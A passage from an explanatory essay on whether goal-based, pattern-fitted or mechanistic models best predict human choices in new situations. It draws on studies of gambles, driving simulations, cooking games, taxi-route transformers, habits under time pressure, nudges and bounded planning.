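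The forest is flexible enough to learn quirks of one group, such as a fondness for prizes with lucky digits, but this does not seem to explain its failures. The researchers tested the explanation with the 30-country study, in which 29 groups were asked about the same 28 gambles and the remaining group was asked about 24 of them. If the forest had learned the quirks of one country, it should still have failed in the next. But the theories and the pattern-fitted models had indistinguishable ranges of error, and the shortfalls of the two kinds of model were much closer than before.

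Next, the researchers kept the people the same and changed the gambles. They took the 24 gambles that every group had seen, combined the answers from all 30 countries, and used the answers about one gamble to predict those about another. The theories did much better than the pattern-fitted models, and their lead was larger than in the original test. The theories also did better when the researchers trained the models on three or five gambles instead of one.

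An invented example in the paper shows why. Suppose one group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree that has seen only this gamble predicts $3 for every gamble. Expected utility theory also predicts $3 for this one, because the modeller has fitted v to it. If another group values the same gamble at $4, both predictions are $1 too low. Now suppose a new gamble has a 10% chance of paying $20 and otherwise pays $10, and people value it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, even though the gamble always pays at least $10. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11.

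In the real data, three of the 44 groups had seen only gambles with fixed prizes and varying probabilities. When the researchers trained on one of these groups, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for all other pairings. The three groups account for 129 of the 1,892 pairings, about 7%. The forest's upper limit of 6.42 excludes only the worst 5%, so these groups may explain much of its size. A forecaster could have spotted this problem by looking at the gambles, before anyone in the new group had answered.

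So a theory's structure helps most when the situation is new, such as soup at an untried price of £8, and much less when only the people are new. If a canteen manager has already tried several prices and wants to know how staff in a second office will respond to the same ones, a pattern-fitted model may work just as well as a theory-based one. The manager can't learn from either kind of model how the second office differs from the first.

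Similar evidence exists for policy. Wu reports that Gechter and colleagues (2019) found that structural economic models gave better recommendations about cash payments to families in new settings than pattern-fitted models did. Neither study tested a full model of how people reach their decisions. Andrews and colleagues also trained their pattern-fitted models on little data, usually from a single group, and the gap narrowed when they used three groups.

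### Thousands of gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They asked people online to choose between two gambles in roughly 13,000 different problems. With this many problems, flexible neural networks predicted people's choices better than the classic theories did. The researchers also used the networks to search for a better theory. In the most accurate theory they found, how people treat prizes and probabilities depends on which two gambles they are comparing.

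They tested these models on problems held out from the training data but taken from the same experiment. The test was therefore more like predicting a tenth of a group's answers from the other nine tenths than predicting a new group's answers.

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on choices13k with models trained on laboratory data. What a network learned depended on the dataset used to train it. In some problems one gamble is better than the other whatever a person's attitude to risk, yet the choices in choices13k were closer to an even split than one would expect. The researchers suspected that these participants chose more randomly, so they added a model of random choice to a network trained on laboratory data. The combined model predicted choices13k better than any other model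 that hadn't been trained on that dataset.

This complicates the idea that structure matters little when only the people are new. A network's predictions got worse when only the participants and the conditions in which they chose had changed, and adding a simple assumption about how people make mistakes removed part of the error. The 30-country study may have shown less of this problem because its groups all did the same experiment.

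### Giving a theory to a pattern-fitted model

A modeller can also calculate a theory's prediction for each gamble and give it to a pattern-fitted model as an input. Ori Plonsky and colleagues did this in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), using a theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). BEAST is closer to a mechanistic model than prospect theory is. It assumes people estimate each gamble's average payoff and also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes in biased ways, such as treating every outcome as equally likely. The pattern-fitted model then learns when to rely on BEAST's prediction and how to correct it.

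The researchers compared BEAST with several other theories, including two versions of cumulative prospect theory, both on their own and as inputs to machine learning. They fitted the other theories to 182 problems and tested them on 48 new ones. With BEAST as the only psychological input, the machine learning predictions were about as accurate as using the average choice of 17 people on a problem to predict the next person's choice. BEAST had an advantage because the researchers had also fitted it to choices people made after seeing results, and to 28 problems with unknown probabilities. When data are limited, they recommend starting from a theory that already predicts well, because the combined model is then likely to predict better too.

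A theory can also supply extra training data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) trained models first on 20,000 artificial choices labeled using BEAST, then on real human choices. A model trained this way starts with the theory's assumptions and needs human data to correct any that are wrong.

Plonsky and colleagues published a later version of their study in 2025 with a harder test, which measured how well the combined model could predict choices in experimental contexts absent from its training data. Its predictions were better than those made by carrying over people's results from other contexts. On large datasets, the model also beat neural networks trained without BEAST, so the theory was useful even when there was plenty of data.

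## Which models best predict driving, navigation and household tasks in a new setting?

Unlike choosing a gamble, driving across town or tidying a room takes a long series of decisions, and other people react along the way. Robotics engineers need to predict this kind of behaviour, often in a street or kitchen new to the robot, and they have tried all three kinds of model.

### A robot car and a simulated driver

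Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), compared a goal-based model of a driver with a pattern-fitted one. A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, so it has to move left while another car is coming up from behind. The robot does best by merging in front of this car, whose driver will slow down to make room. If the robot doesn't expect this, it waits for the car to pass and loses time.

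The driver was a simulation that planned five steps ahead, balancing progress against avoiding other cars, staying in its lane and driving smoothly. The goal-based model had these goals and this planning method built in, so it only had to learn how much weight the driver gave each goal. The pattern-fitted model was a neural network that had to learn from examples how the driver moved. Both models were first trained on examples of the driver alone on the road.

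With no further data, the robot that used the goal-based model merged in front of the driver. Its model included the driver's wish to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down. The network had been trained without any examples of the driver reacting to another car, and the robot that used it waited. The researchers then gave both models examples in which the robot drove nearby at a constant speed, but only the goal-based model improved. Letting the robot collect its own examples didn't help the network either, because the robot always waited and so never recorded the driver making room. The network caught up only when the researchers supplied examples from a robot that already knew the best manoeuvre, and it needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based model.

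The goal-based model had a large advantage, since the simulated driver matched its assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues therefore altered the driver in eight ways. One altered driver planned only one step ahead, and another couldn't see cars in its blind spots. A "panicking" driver went slowly and came to a complete stop if a car came within two lengths behind it, while an "aggressive" one tried to stay in front of the robot. The researchers retrained both models on the altered drivers. The goal-based model still did better with little data, and the network usually matched it with more data but never did better. This is surprising, because a flexible model with plenty of data should beat one based on false assumptions.

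The researchers measured how well the robot drove rather than how accurately it predicted, which partly explains the result. The robot planned only a few steps ahead. Merging in front of the aggressive driver was the better choice over the whole drive but not over those few steps, so with perfect predictions the robot would have waited. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, which made merging look worthwhile even in the short run. This mistake offset the robot's short-sighted planning, but with a different task or a better planner, the same mistake could have made its driving worse. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with enough of the right data would usually do better in the end.

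They also tested the models trained on the original driver on the altered drivers, without retraining. The goal-based model tended to transfer better. But three of the alterations slowed the driver, which made merging easier, and the robot with the goal-based model was going to merge anyway, so its good results with these drivers don't show that it predicted them accurately. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver and tried to get them to move over. Almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan in that task, so the task couldn't show which model was better.

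*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares eight models of human driving and six of people handing over an object. Two of the driving models, Gipps and Krauß, are formulas for keeping a safe speed, and in simulation they never crashed or left the road. Human drivers sometimes do both, so a perfect safety record does not show that a model drives like a person.

### Cooking with an unusual partner

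Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, studied Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. The researchers built two kinds of simulated player from recordings of people playing together, about 30 games in each of four kitchens.

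One model was a pattern-fitted imitation, which learned to choose the move a person would make in each situation. The other was a planner that listed the remaining tasks, picked one and worked out a path to it. The researchers also gave the planner some human limits, so it paused, sometimes took a poor step and looked only a few tasks ahead. It was therefore mainly goal-based, with a few mechanistic parts.

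When these players cooked with a range of simulated partners, the imitation scored 72 on average and the planner 78, so they seemed about equally good in ordinary games. The researchers then tested them in situations that are rare in ordinary play but have an obvious right move, such as finding a finished soup on the counter. The table shows how often each player made the right move.

| What is unusual | Imitation | Planner with human limits |
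|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | 21% | 81% |
| What the partner is doing | 45% | 74% |
| What the partner has been doing for some time, such as standing still | 29% | 53% |

The imitation model had few examples of these situations, and its errors could compound as the racing program's did. The planner could still determine that the soup needed to be delivered.

These tests measured whether a player acted sensibly, which is different from whether it acted as a person would have. A distracted person, for example, might also leave the soup on the counter. The researchers chose situations in which they thought a person with time to plan would know what to do, but they didn't test people in the same situations for comparison.

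Knott and colleagues also used the simulated players as practice partners for a robot cook. Robots that practised with the planner did better in unusual kitchens than those that practised with the imitation model, but about the same or worse in the other tests. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers started the practice games from a wide variety of situations in the human recordings, so more varied practice gave much of the same benefit as a better model of the partner.

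### A taxi network and its detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that varied training made an even bigger difference. They trained transformers to give turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but a computer worked out the routes between them. One transformer learned from the shortest routes and another from random, meandering routes to the destination.

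The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of start and end points outside its training data. The researchers then introduced detours. Each turn the network chose had some chance of being replaced with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. The table shows how often the whole route was valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
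|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of journeys that long include at least one. The network's failure rate rose by about the same amount, so a single detour seems to have usually been enough to make it fail. A program with the true street map would have found a valid route every time.

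The network trained on random routes was larger and had about 30 times as many examples, but these differences probably don't explain its success. A third network was just as large and trained on 31 million slight variations on shortest routes, but only 3% of its routes were valid when there was a 10% chance of detours.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, and they concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagreed in *World Modeling in Transformers*, after examining the same network's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity that the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to represent a different intersection,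 the network usually chose a turn that would have been right from there. The network also tracked the direction of the destination and favoured legal turns towards it.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes illegal turns because it loses its place on the map. This happens mostly when it has already made many turns and is still far from the destination, a combination that almost never occurred in training. In their version of the detour test, the network completed 63% of journeys, and 72% when they kept strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position. The network trained on shortest routes completed none, and they could reliably read only 13% of intersections from it.

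So a pattern-fitted network can learn two important parts of a goal-based model, a map and the direction of the goal, without anyone building them in. But it learned them from routes that wandered all over the city. Forecasters who use records of real commuters have data more like the shortest routes, because most people don't choose their route to work at random.

Both studies tested whether a network had learned the streets well enough to recover from a detour. They didn't test predictions of human drivers, and a network that passes could still be wrong about which way a taxi driver would go. To predict real travellers, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, recommends imitation when the new situation is close to those in the data. It favours inferring a reward function when part of that function should stay the same while roads or destinations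 change. But *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that inferred rewards may not transfer to roads of a different shape or to different amounts of traffic. For example, a reward function inferred from drivers on a quiet motorway might give a high value to a 60-metre gap to the car in front, which few drivers could keep in the rush hour.

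### People as short programs

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) take a mechanistic approach, arguing that people often follow simple scripts in everyday life. For example, we can predict that someone waiting at a pedestrian crossing will cross when the light turns green, without knowing where they are going or why.

Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), writes such scripts as computer programs. It first shows a language model what an agent has done so far, for example over 20 moves, and asks for short programs that would behave the same way. In the main experiments it collects 30 of these. It then gives each program a weight based on how plausible the language model finds it and how well it reproduces the agent's moves:

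weight ∝ p(program) × p(move 1 | program) × p(move 2 | program) × …

ROTE allows for some randomness by giving most of the probability to the move a program predicts and dividing the rest among the other moves. Suppose there are six possible moves, and the predicted one gets 90% and each of the others gets 2%. Two programs start out equally plausible. The first predicts all three of an agent's moves correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The second gets one move wrong, which gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0162. The first program is therefore 45 times as likely as the second and gets about 98% of the weight. To predict the next move, ROTE runs the programs in the current situation and takes a weighted vote.

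Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE in a small grid with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts for the characters, such as "walk left until you hit a wall, then right until you hit a wall" and "carry a green block to a corner". They compared ROTE with a network trained to imitate the characters, a language model that predicted moves directly, and AutoToM. AutoToM is a goal-based method that uses a language model to suggest goals and beliefs, then works out which ones best explain the behaviour. They also tested all these methods in a household simulator, where the agents were language models doing chores such as putting away toys.

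ROTE beat all three alternatives. The table shows the best result for each method that used a language model, and the expected score from random guessing.

| What the method had to predict | ROTE | AutoToM | Direct prediction | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted characters' next ten moves | 52% | 20% | 34% | 17% |
| Human players' next ten moves | 33% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Household agents' next action | 54% | 5% | 33% | 5% |

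AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three tests. With two of the three language models tested, it got nothing right, which suggests that these small models couldn't run the method properly. ROTE's lead over AutoToM is therefore weak evidence about how ROTE would compare with a working goal-based model. The results are better evidence that programs can beat imitation and direct prediction.

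The human players were ten people who acted out the ten scripts without seeing the code, making 30 moves for each. Another 25 people then watched some of this play and predicted the next five moves. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these 25 people, although they had first watched three extra examples. It did better on some repetitive scripts, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at predicting players who were pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. People were also better at predicting a clockwise patrol, which is repetitive, so whether a task is repetitive or goal-directed explains only part of the difference.

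The researchers tested ROTE in a new setting by showing it 20 moves by a scripted character and then putting the same character in a different grid. ROTE had to predict the character's next ten moves using the programs and weights from the first grid. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still better than the alternatives. A program can transfer because it describes how the character responds to its surroundings. A rule such as "turn when you hit a wall" works wherever the walls are, while a list of the character's past moves would be useless in a new grid.

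### Planners and rule-followers

Suppose two delivery robots take the same path from an office's front door to its kitchen every day. One plans the shortest route, and the other keeps the wall on its right. If someone opens a door on the left that leads straight to the kitchen, the planner goes through it and the wall-follower stays on the usual path. If someone instead opens a cupboard on the right, the wall-follower goes in and the planner drives past. A goal-based model would predict the planner correctly in both cases, and a short program would do the same for the wall-follower.

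The goal-based model succeeded in the driving study largely because the simulated drivers were planners. Even most of the altered drivers chose their movements by planning, though they planned badly or had different goals. The panicking driver's emergency stop was one of the few fixed rules. Someone who drives mostly by rules of thumb would be a much harder test of the model.

The cooking study used recordings of real people, but its tests treated the planner's answer as the correct one. If a player always fetched onions, even when a finished soup was waiting, a model that predicted this perfectly would fail the test. The study still shows that imitation can break down in unfamiliar situations, whether or not people plan. The taxi network trained on shortest routes shows this too, but those routes came from a perfect planner, so a goal-based model with the right map was almost certain to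 succeed.

ROTE had the opposite advantage. Seven of the ten scripts were simple rules that involved no search for the best route, and the human players were following instructions. In the new grid, the scripted characters would keep following their rules, whereas a person might have thought of a better way to do the task. This explanation fits the household agents less well, because they pursued goals and ROTE still predicted them best. A program can include a goal, such as "find the nearest toy and put it away", so describing an agent as a program doesn't rule out planning. Jha and colleagues found that forcing the programs into a rigid sequence of states made predictions of these agents less accurate, and they suggest that goal-based methods might suit such tasks better.

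None of these studies recorded how people pursuing their own goals behaved before and after a change in their surroundings. Commuters and cooks probably plan some actions and do others by rule, as the students who changed university seem to have done. To find out which actions are planned, a researcher could make a small change, like opening one of the office doors, and observe what people do. The researcher could then forecast their response to a bigger change.

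## Which questions need a model of how the mind works?

Opening an office door gives people a new option, which a goal-based model can include. Other changes leave the options and their results unchanged. For example, a pension provider might pre-tick a box on a form, a shopper might have two seconds to choose instead of two minutes, or a driver might have been awake all night.

### What the choice formula leaves out

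The exponential choice formula uses only the available actions, their utilities and the constant b. It doesn't include the time available, the hours since the agent last slept or the state of the agent's brain. If the actions and utilities are the same, the formula makes the same prediction for a tired driver as for a rested one.

A modeller could lower b to account for the extra mistakes people make when they are tired or hurried. But the formula doesn't determine how far to lower it, and a lower b only makes choices more random. Suppose someone must press one of four keys, and the three wrong keys are equally useless. The formula makes those three keys equally likely whatever the value of b. If a hurried person presses the right key 43% of the time, then under the formula they should press each wrong key 19% of the time.

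Drugs can also change what someone wants. If the modeller knows that a medicine halves Maria's appetite, they can lower the value she puts on a filling meal in the model and recompute her plan. But they can't learn from her goals which medicines would do this.

### Half a second to respond

*Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick et al., 2019) showed that people's mistakes can be far from random when they are hurried. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar letters, and practised 4,000 times over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the letters. With no time limit, people mastered the new arrangement in about 44 attempts, hardly more than the 40 they needed for letters they had barely practised, so they seemed to have formed no habit.

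Next, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, people could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key for a swapped letter, and with more time, they usually pressed the new one. In the first 0.3 seconds after accurate responses became possible, people pressed the old key 25 percentage points more often after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

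The researchers explained this with a mechanistic model in which two processes run side by side. A fast process prepares the old key, and a slower one prepares the new key, which then replaces the old one. When the tone sounds, the person presses whichever key is ready, or guesses if neither is. Leaving out occasional lapses,

P(old key) = A × (1 − B) + ¼ × (1 − A) × (1 − B)

where A and B are the chances that the fast and slow processes have finished by then. Suppose A is 80% and B is 40%. The person presses the old key 51% of the time, the new key 43% of the time, and each of the other two keys 3% of the time. The choice formula, with the same accuracy, would have given the old key only 19%.

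Hardwick and colleagues compared this model with one that had no habit. The model without a habit is close to a goal-based model with a delay before the answer is ready. The model with the habit fitted 17 of the 22 people better after four days of practice, but the model without it fitted 21 of them better after minimal practice.

They also tested the model on 14 new people who had practised for 20 days. These people pressed the old key even more often when rushed. They took the model fitted to the four-day group and changed only the speed of the fast process, which they estimated from the letters whose keys had stayed the same. The model closely predicted the increase. In the example above, raising A from 80% to 95% raises old-key presses from 51% to 58%. Practice can therefore make slips more common by making a habit faster, even if the habit is no harder to override.

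In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) repeated the swapped-response test with 28 people after six days of training. Old responses were about 28 percentage points more common with the shortest preparation times than with the longest. The researchers gave another 29 people the same training, then told them that one of the rewards had lost its value, so they should not respond when it was on offer. Even when rushed, these people held back about 83% of the time, and they made no fewer slips when they had more time. Rushed people also responded less often in general. After allowing for this, the researchers found more habitual responding under time pressure, but the effect was only about a seventh as large as with swapped responses. So a forecaster needs to know whether people must switch to a different response or stop responding.

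### Disrupting the planner

In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (2013), Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in a small area of the brain for at least 20 minutes. Twenty-five people then played the two-step task, which distinguishes planning from repeating rewarded choices. Each person played on three days, with a different site stimulated beforehand each day. The sites were the right and left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, and the top of the head as a control.

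The rules and the player's goal were the same each day, so a goal-based model predicts no difference between days. But people planned less after stimulation on the right than after the control. Their tendency to repeat winning choices did not change significantly, and the balance between planning and repetition shifted towards repetition. Lowering b would have weakened both planning and repetition.

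The evidence is limited because stimulating the right side did not have a significantly different effect from stimulating the left. Stimulating the left side seemed to impair planning less in people with greater working memory capacity. In a separate study, Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues (2014) tried to increase planning by passing a weak current through the right-hand area in 22 people. They found no detectable effect, though the study had only about a 60% chance of detecting a real one. Knowing that an area is involved in planning therefore isn't enough to predict how every kind of stimulation will affect planning.

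### Does a default change anything?

A default is the option that applies if someone does nothing. Employees who are enrolled in a pension and can tick a box to leave have almost the same options as employees who must tick a box to join. The simplest goal-based model therefore predicts almost no difference in how many end up with a pension. Yet *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* cites a study in which employees were 50% more likely to have a retirement plan when enrolment was automatic.

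Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose as before. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results on nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of this size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 67%.

Journals may have published the successes and left out the failures. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data using several models of how this selection might have worked, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The estimated average effect fell to 0.04, which would raise a share of 50% to only about 52%. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputed the original conclusion.

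For nudges that change the structure of a choice, Maier and colleagues' correction for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. It was unclear from the evidence whether the true average was zero. Maier and colleagues gave no separate figure for defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the average effect of defaults at 0.58, based on only 14 results, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00. Publication bias could have inflated this figure too.

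An average near zero can hide large effects in both directions, so it doesn't necessarily support the goal-based model. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post on these reanalyses, Maier and colleagues' method implies that the true effects of different nudges have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.04, about 30% of nudges have an effect above 0.2, and about 21% backfire by at least that much. The post also argues that the low average depends on assuming a symmetrical bell curve. The results might instead come from many nudges that do almost nothing and a few that work well. Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges might be effective.

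Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original and the corrected averages are meaningless because the studies are too different to combine. In one study, a cafeteria served larger portions and customers ate more. A goal-based model could have predicted this, because larger portions change what people get for their money.

An employer needs to know what a particular default will do, which depends on why people stick with it. *Citizen Views on an Opt-Out Approach to National Electronic Health Records* lists several possible reasons: people put off decisions that require them to act, they may give more weight to possible losses than to possible gains, and they may take the default as a recommendation. A goal-based model can include the last of these, because a recommendation changes what people believe about the options.

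Suppose an employer enrols its staff in a pension with high charges. Staff may stay because they trust the employer's recommendation or because they are putting off the paperwork, and the enrolment figures fit both explanations. If a newspaper then reported the charges, many staff would leave if they had stayed out of trust. If they had been putting off the paperwork, the article might make little difference, and a deadline for choosing a pension might work better.

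### A simulated fly brain

Researchers can also model the brain itself. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the central brain of a fruit fly from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron has an electrical potential that gradually leaks away. A neuron fires when its potential reaches a threshold, and its firing changes the potential of each neuron it connects to in proportion to the strength of the connection.

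For example, suppose neuron C fires at a potential of 10 units. A signal from neuron A adds 6 units and one from neuron B adds 5, so C fires only if both signals arrive close together. To predict what would happen if B stopped working, a modeller deletes B and runs the simulation again. A modeller can't do this with a goal-based model of a hungry fly, because no part of that model represents B.

The simulation accurately predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs in order to extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. These tests concerned the fly's brain, not its behaviour in a new environment. A map of the connections between neurons at one moment also can't show how those connections would change as a fly learned about a new place.

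### Networks with four units or fewer

Researchers rarely have a direct description of an agent's mechanism, so they usually infer it from the agent's choices. In a classical model, they write the learning rule themselves, for example that each win raises the value of the chosen option by a fixed fraction. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead learned the rule from the data by training recurrent networks, which carry information from one choice to the next. These networks had only one to four units and often outperformed classical models.

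A network with one unit stores only one number, so a researcher can plot how each win or loss changes it. The plot might show that a loss matters less after a long run of wins. The network starts as a pattern-fitted model, but it is small enough to suggest a mechanism.

A person could still be using a different rule that leads to the same choices. The comparison with classical models also did not test predictions in a new environment. A rule that predicts choices well while the odds of winning change slowly may fail if the odds suddenly reverse.

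### Would a complete model make goals unnecessary?

A perfect physical model of a person and everything around them would predict every movement the person made after a change such as a drug, a deadline or a higher price, without any reference to goals. Dennett accepts that physics could do this in principle, and in *True Believers* he imagines Martians who predict people this way. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the phone and how his vocal cords will vibrate.

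Dennett replies that the Martians could still miss something real. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have responded the same way. Someone who knows what the broker wants and believes can see what these cases have in common, while Martians who see only particles would have to calculate each case separately.

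This reply doesn't show that prediction requires attributing goals. To find out what the broker would do if the share price doubled, the Martians could change the price in their model and run it again. They would need a way to recognise the broker's order among all the moving particles, but they could define an order by its effect on the exchange's records. Attributing goals gives a shorter way to work out which differences matter, which is a large advantage for anyone who can't run the calculation for every case.

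Dennett's other example shows how much detail a goal-based prediction can leave out. Mrs Gardner answers the phone and learns that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating details such as how the car slows at a junction five miles away and avoids a collision. The human can ignore most of these details because a driver who wants to get home will usually find a way around minor obstacles.

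Predictions from goals are less detailed. Dennett says they can narrow a chess player's legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones but can't show exactly what a share trader will buy and sell. He also admits that the method can fail when people are tired or malfunctioning, and compares such cases to trying to draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. John McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) likewise holds that concepts such as belief are meaningful only in approximate theories.

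Goals can predict someone's behaviour well even if the brain has no separate parts that match those goals. Dennett treats the existence of such parts as a further claim that needs its own evidence. So a modeller who has correctly predicted a commuter's route for years can't work out from that success how a sleeping pill would affect the commuter's driving.

Nobody has a complete physical model of a person, so forecasters have to choose which parts of the mechanism to include. Hardwick and colleagues needed only the timing of two processes to predict which key people in a hurry would press. Their model included how long people took to work out the right key, but not how they did it. The researchers identified the right key from what the participants were trying to do.

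## Can one model combine goals with habits and biases?

Hardwick and colleagues' model of hurried key presses combined a goal with a habit, but it covered only one task with four keys. Other researchers have tried to build more general combinations by starting with a goal-based planner and making it more like a person. They add particular biases, penalize it for thinking, or keep its choices close to what people usually do.

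### A planner with named biases

Alice is walking to lunch. A meal at the vegetarian café is worth 100 to her and a donut is worth 60. The café is 6 minutes away, and she passes a donut shop after 4 minutes. Like many people, she cares much less about a reward if she has to wait for it:

value now = reward / (1 + k × delay)

Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and k measures her impatience. If k is 1 per minute, at the start the donut is worth 60/5 = 12 and the café 100/7, or about 14, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 60 and the café 100/3, or about 33, so she buys the donut. Her colleague Beth has the same tastes but knows that she would give in. She takes a 7-minute route that avoids the shop, because the café is still worth 100/8 = 12.5, more than the donut's 12.

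Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a planner that can be impatient in either of these ways and can hold false beliefs, such as that a closed noodle shop is open. They then inferred the tastes, beliefs and biases that could explain an agent's walks. In one test, the agent ate donuts on two days out of three. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, while a model without the impatience inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% said the agent preferred the café, which is close to an even split.

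The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the donut shop on Alice's route closes, the biased-planner model predicts that she will reach the café. A model that has inferred that Alice loves donuts predicts that she will look for another donut shop. Evans and colleagues compared their model with people's explanations of behaviour, so they did not test forecasts like these.

A bias can reveal what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational agent avoids a dangerous hole whatever its preferences, so an observer learns nothing about them from its behaviour. But an over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more.

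Some evidence from real people suggests that adding a limit to a planner improves its predictions. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people consider all the future consequences of an action. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, instead trained several decision rules that shared one reward function but used different time horizons, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds in a driving game. The program then learned how much weight to give each rule in each situation. In traffic scenarios left out of training, it predicted 72% of players' actions, compared with 63% for the standard method. In a road-crossing game, the figures were 65% and 55%.

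The scenarios were new, but the rules and scoring of the games were not. Mixing several decision rules also makes a model more flexible, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from limited foresight. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies a similar approach to biases in what drivers pay attention to. Its method recovered these biases in real traffic scenes, but the researchers simulated the drivers and already knew their goals.

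### A planner that pays for thinking

Alice's impatience stays the same wherever she goes, but people may use different shortcuts in different places. One way to predict this is to assume that people choose how to think by weighing the benefits against the effort:

value of a planning method = expected reward from its plans − cost per step × number of steps

Suppose looking for a better route to work takes a commuter as much effort as 10 minutes of travel and has a 10% chance of saving 5 minutes a trip. A commuter with 10 trips left in a temporary job can expect to save 5 minutes in total, so it isn't worth looking. One with 100 trips ahead can expect to save 50 minutes and should look. A model in which a fixed share of commuters never reconsider would wrongly predict the same share looking in both cases.

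In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues tested the idea with a game that makes planning visible. Players choose a path and collect the gains and losses along it, which are hidden at first. A player can click on a place to reveal its gain or loss, but must then wait three seconds before clicking again.

In one experiment, the large gains and losses came only at the start of each path for some players, only at the end for others, and anywhere for the rest. When they come at the start, it makes sense to compare the first steps of all the paths. When they come at the end, it makes sense to follow one path to its end before looking at another. When they could be anywhere, the best method was usually to continue along whichever path looked best so far. Each group tended to search in the way that suited its game. Across four experiments,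 in seven of eight environments, the model that planned optimally given the cost of clicking predicted players' clicks better than models that combined fixed shortcuts. Both kinds of model describe the process of planning, so both are partly mechanistic.

Players preferred to examine steps in the order they would take them, even when this had no advantage. The cost of clicking couldn't explain this bias. In a test about planning a road trip, the optimal model gave the best predictions only when it included this preference. Without it, one of the fixed shortcuts did better.

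The experiment with three kinds of game used different players for each kind, and the researchers fitted the models separately for each. It therefore didn't test whether a model fitted to someone in one kind of game could predict how that person would plan in another.

Other studies also suggest that people adjust their thinking to the task. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that people adjust how far ahead they plan, and *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that chess players adjust how long they think about a move. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, a similar trade-off predicted which intermediate goals people set. But the effort of thinking may not fully explain every shortcut, such as London commuters' use of poor routes before the strike.

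### Planning held close to habit

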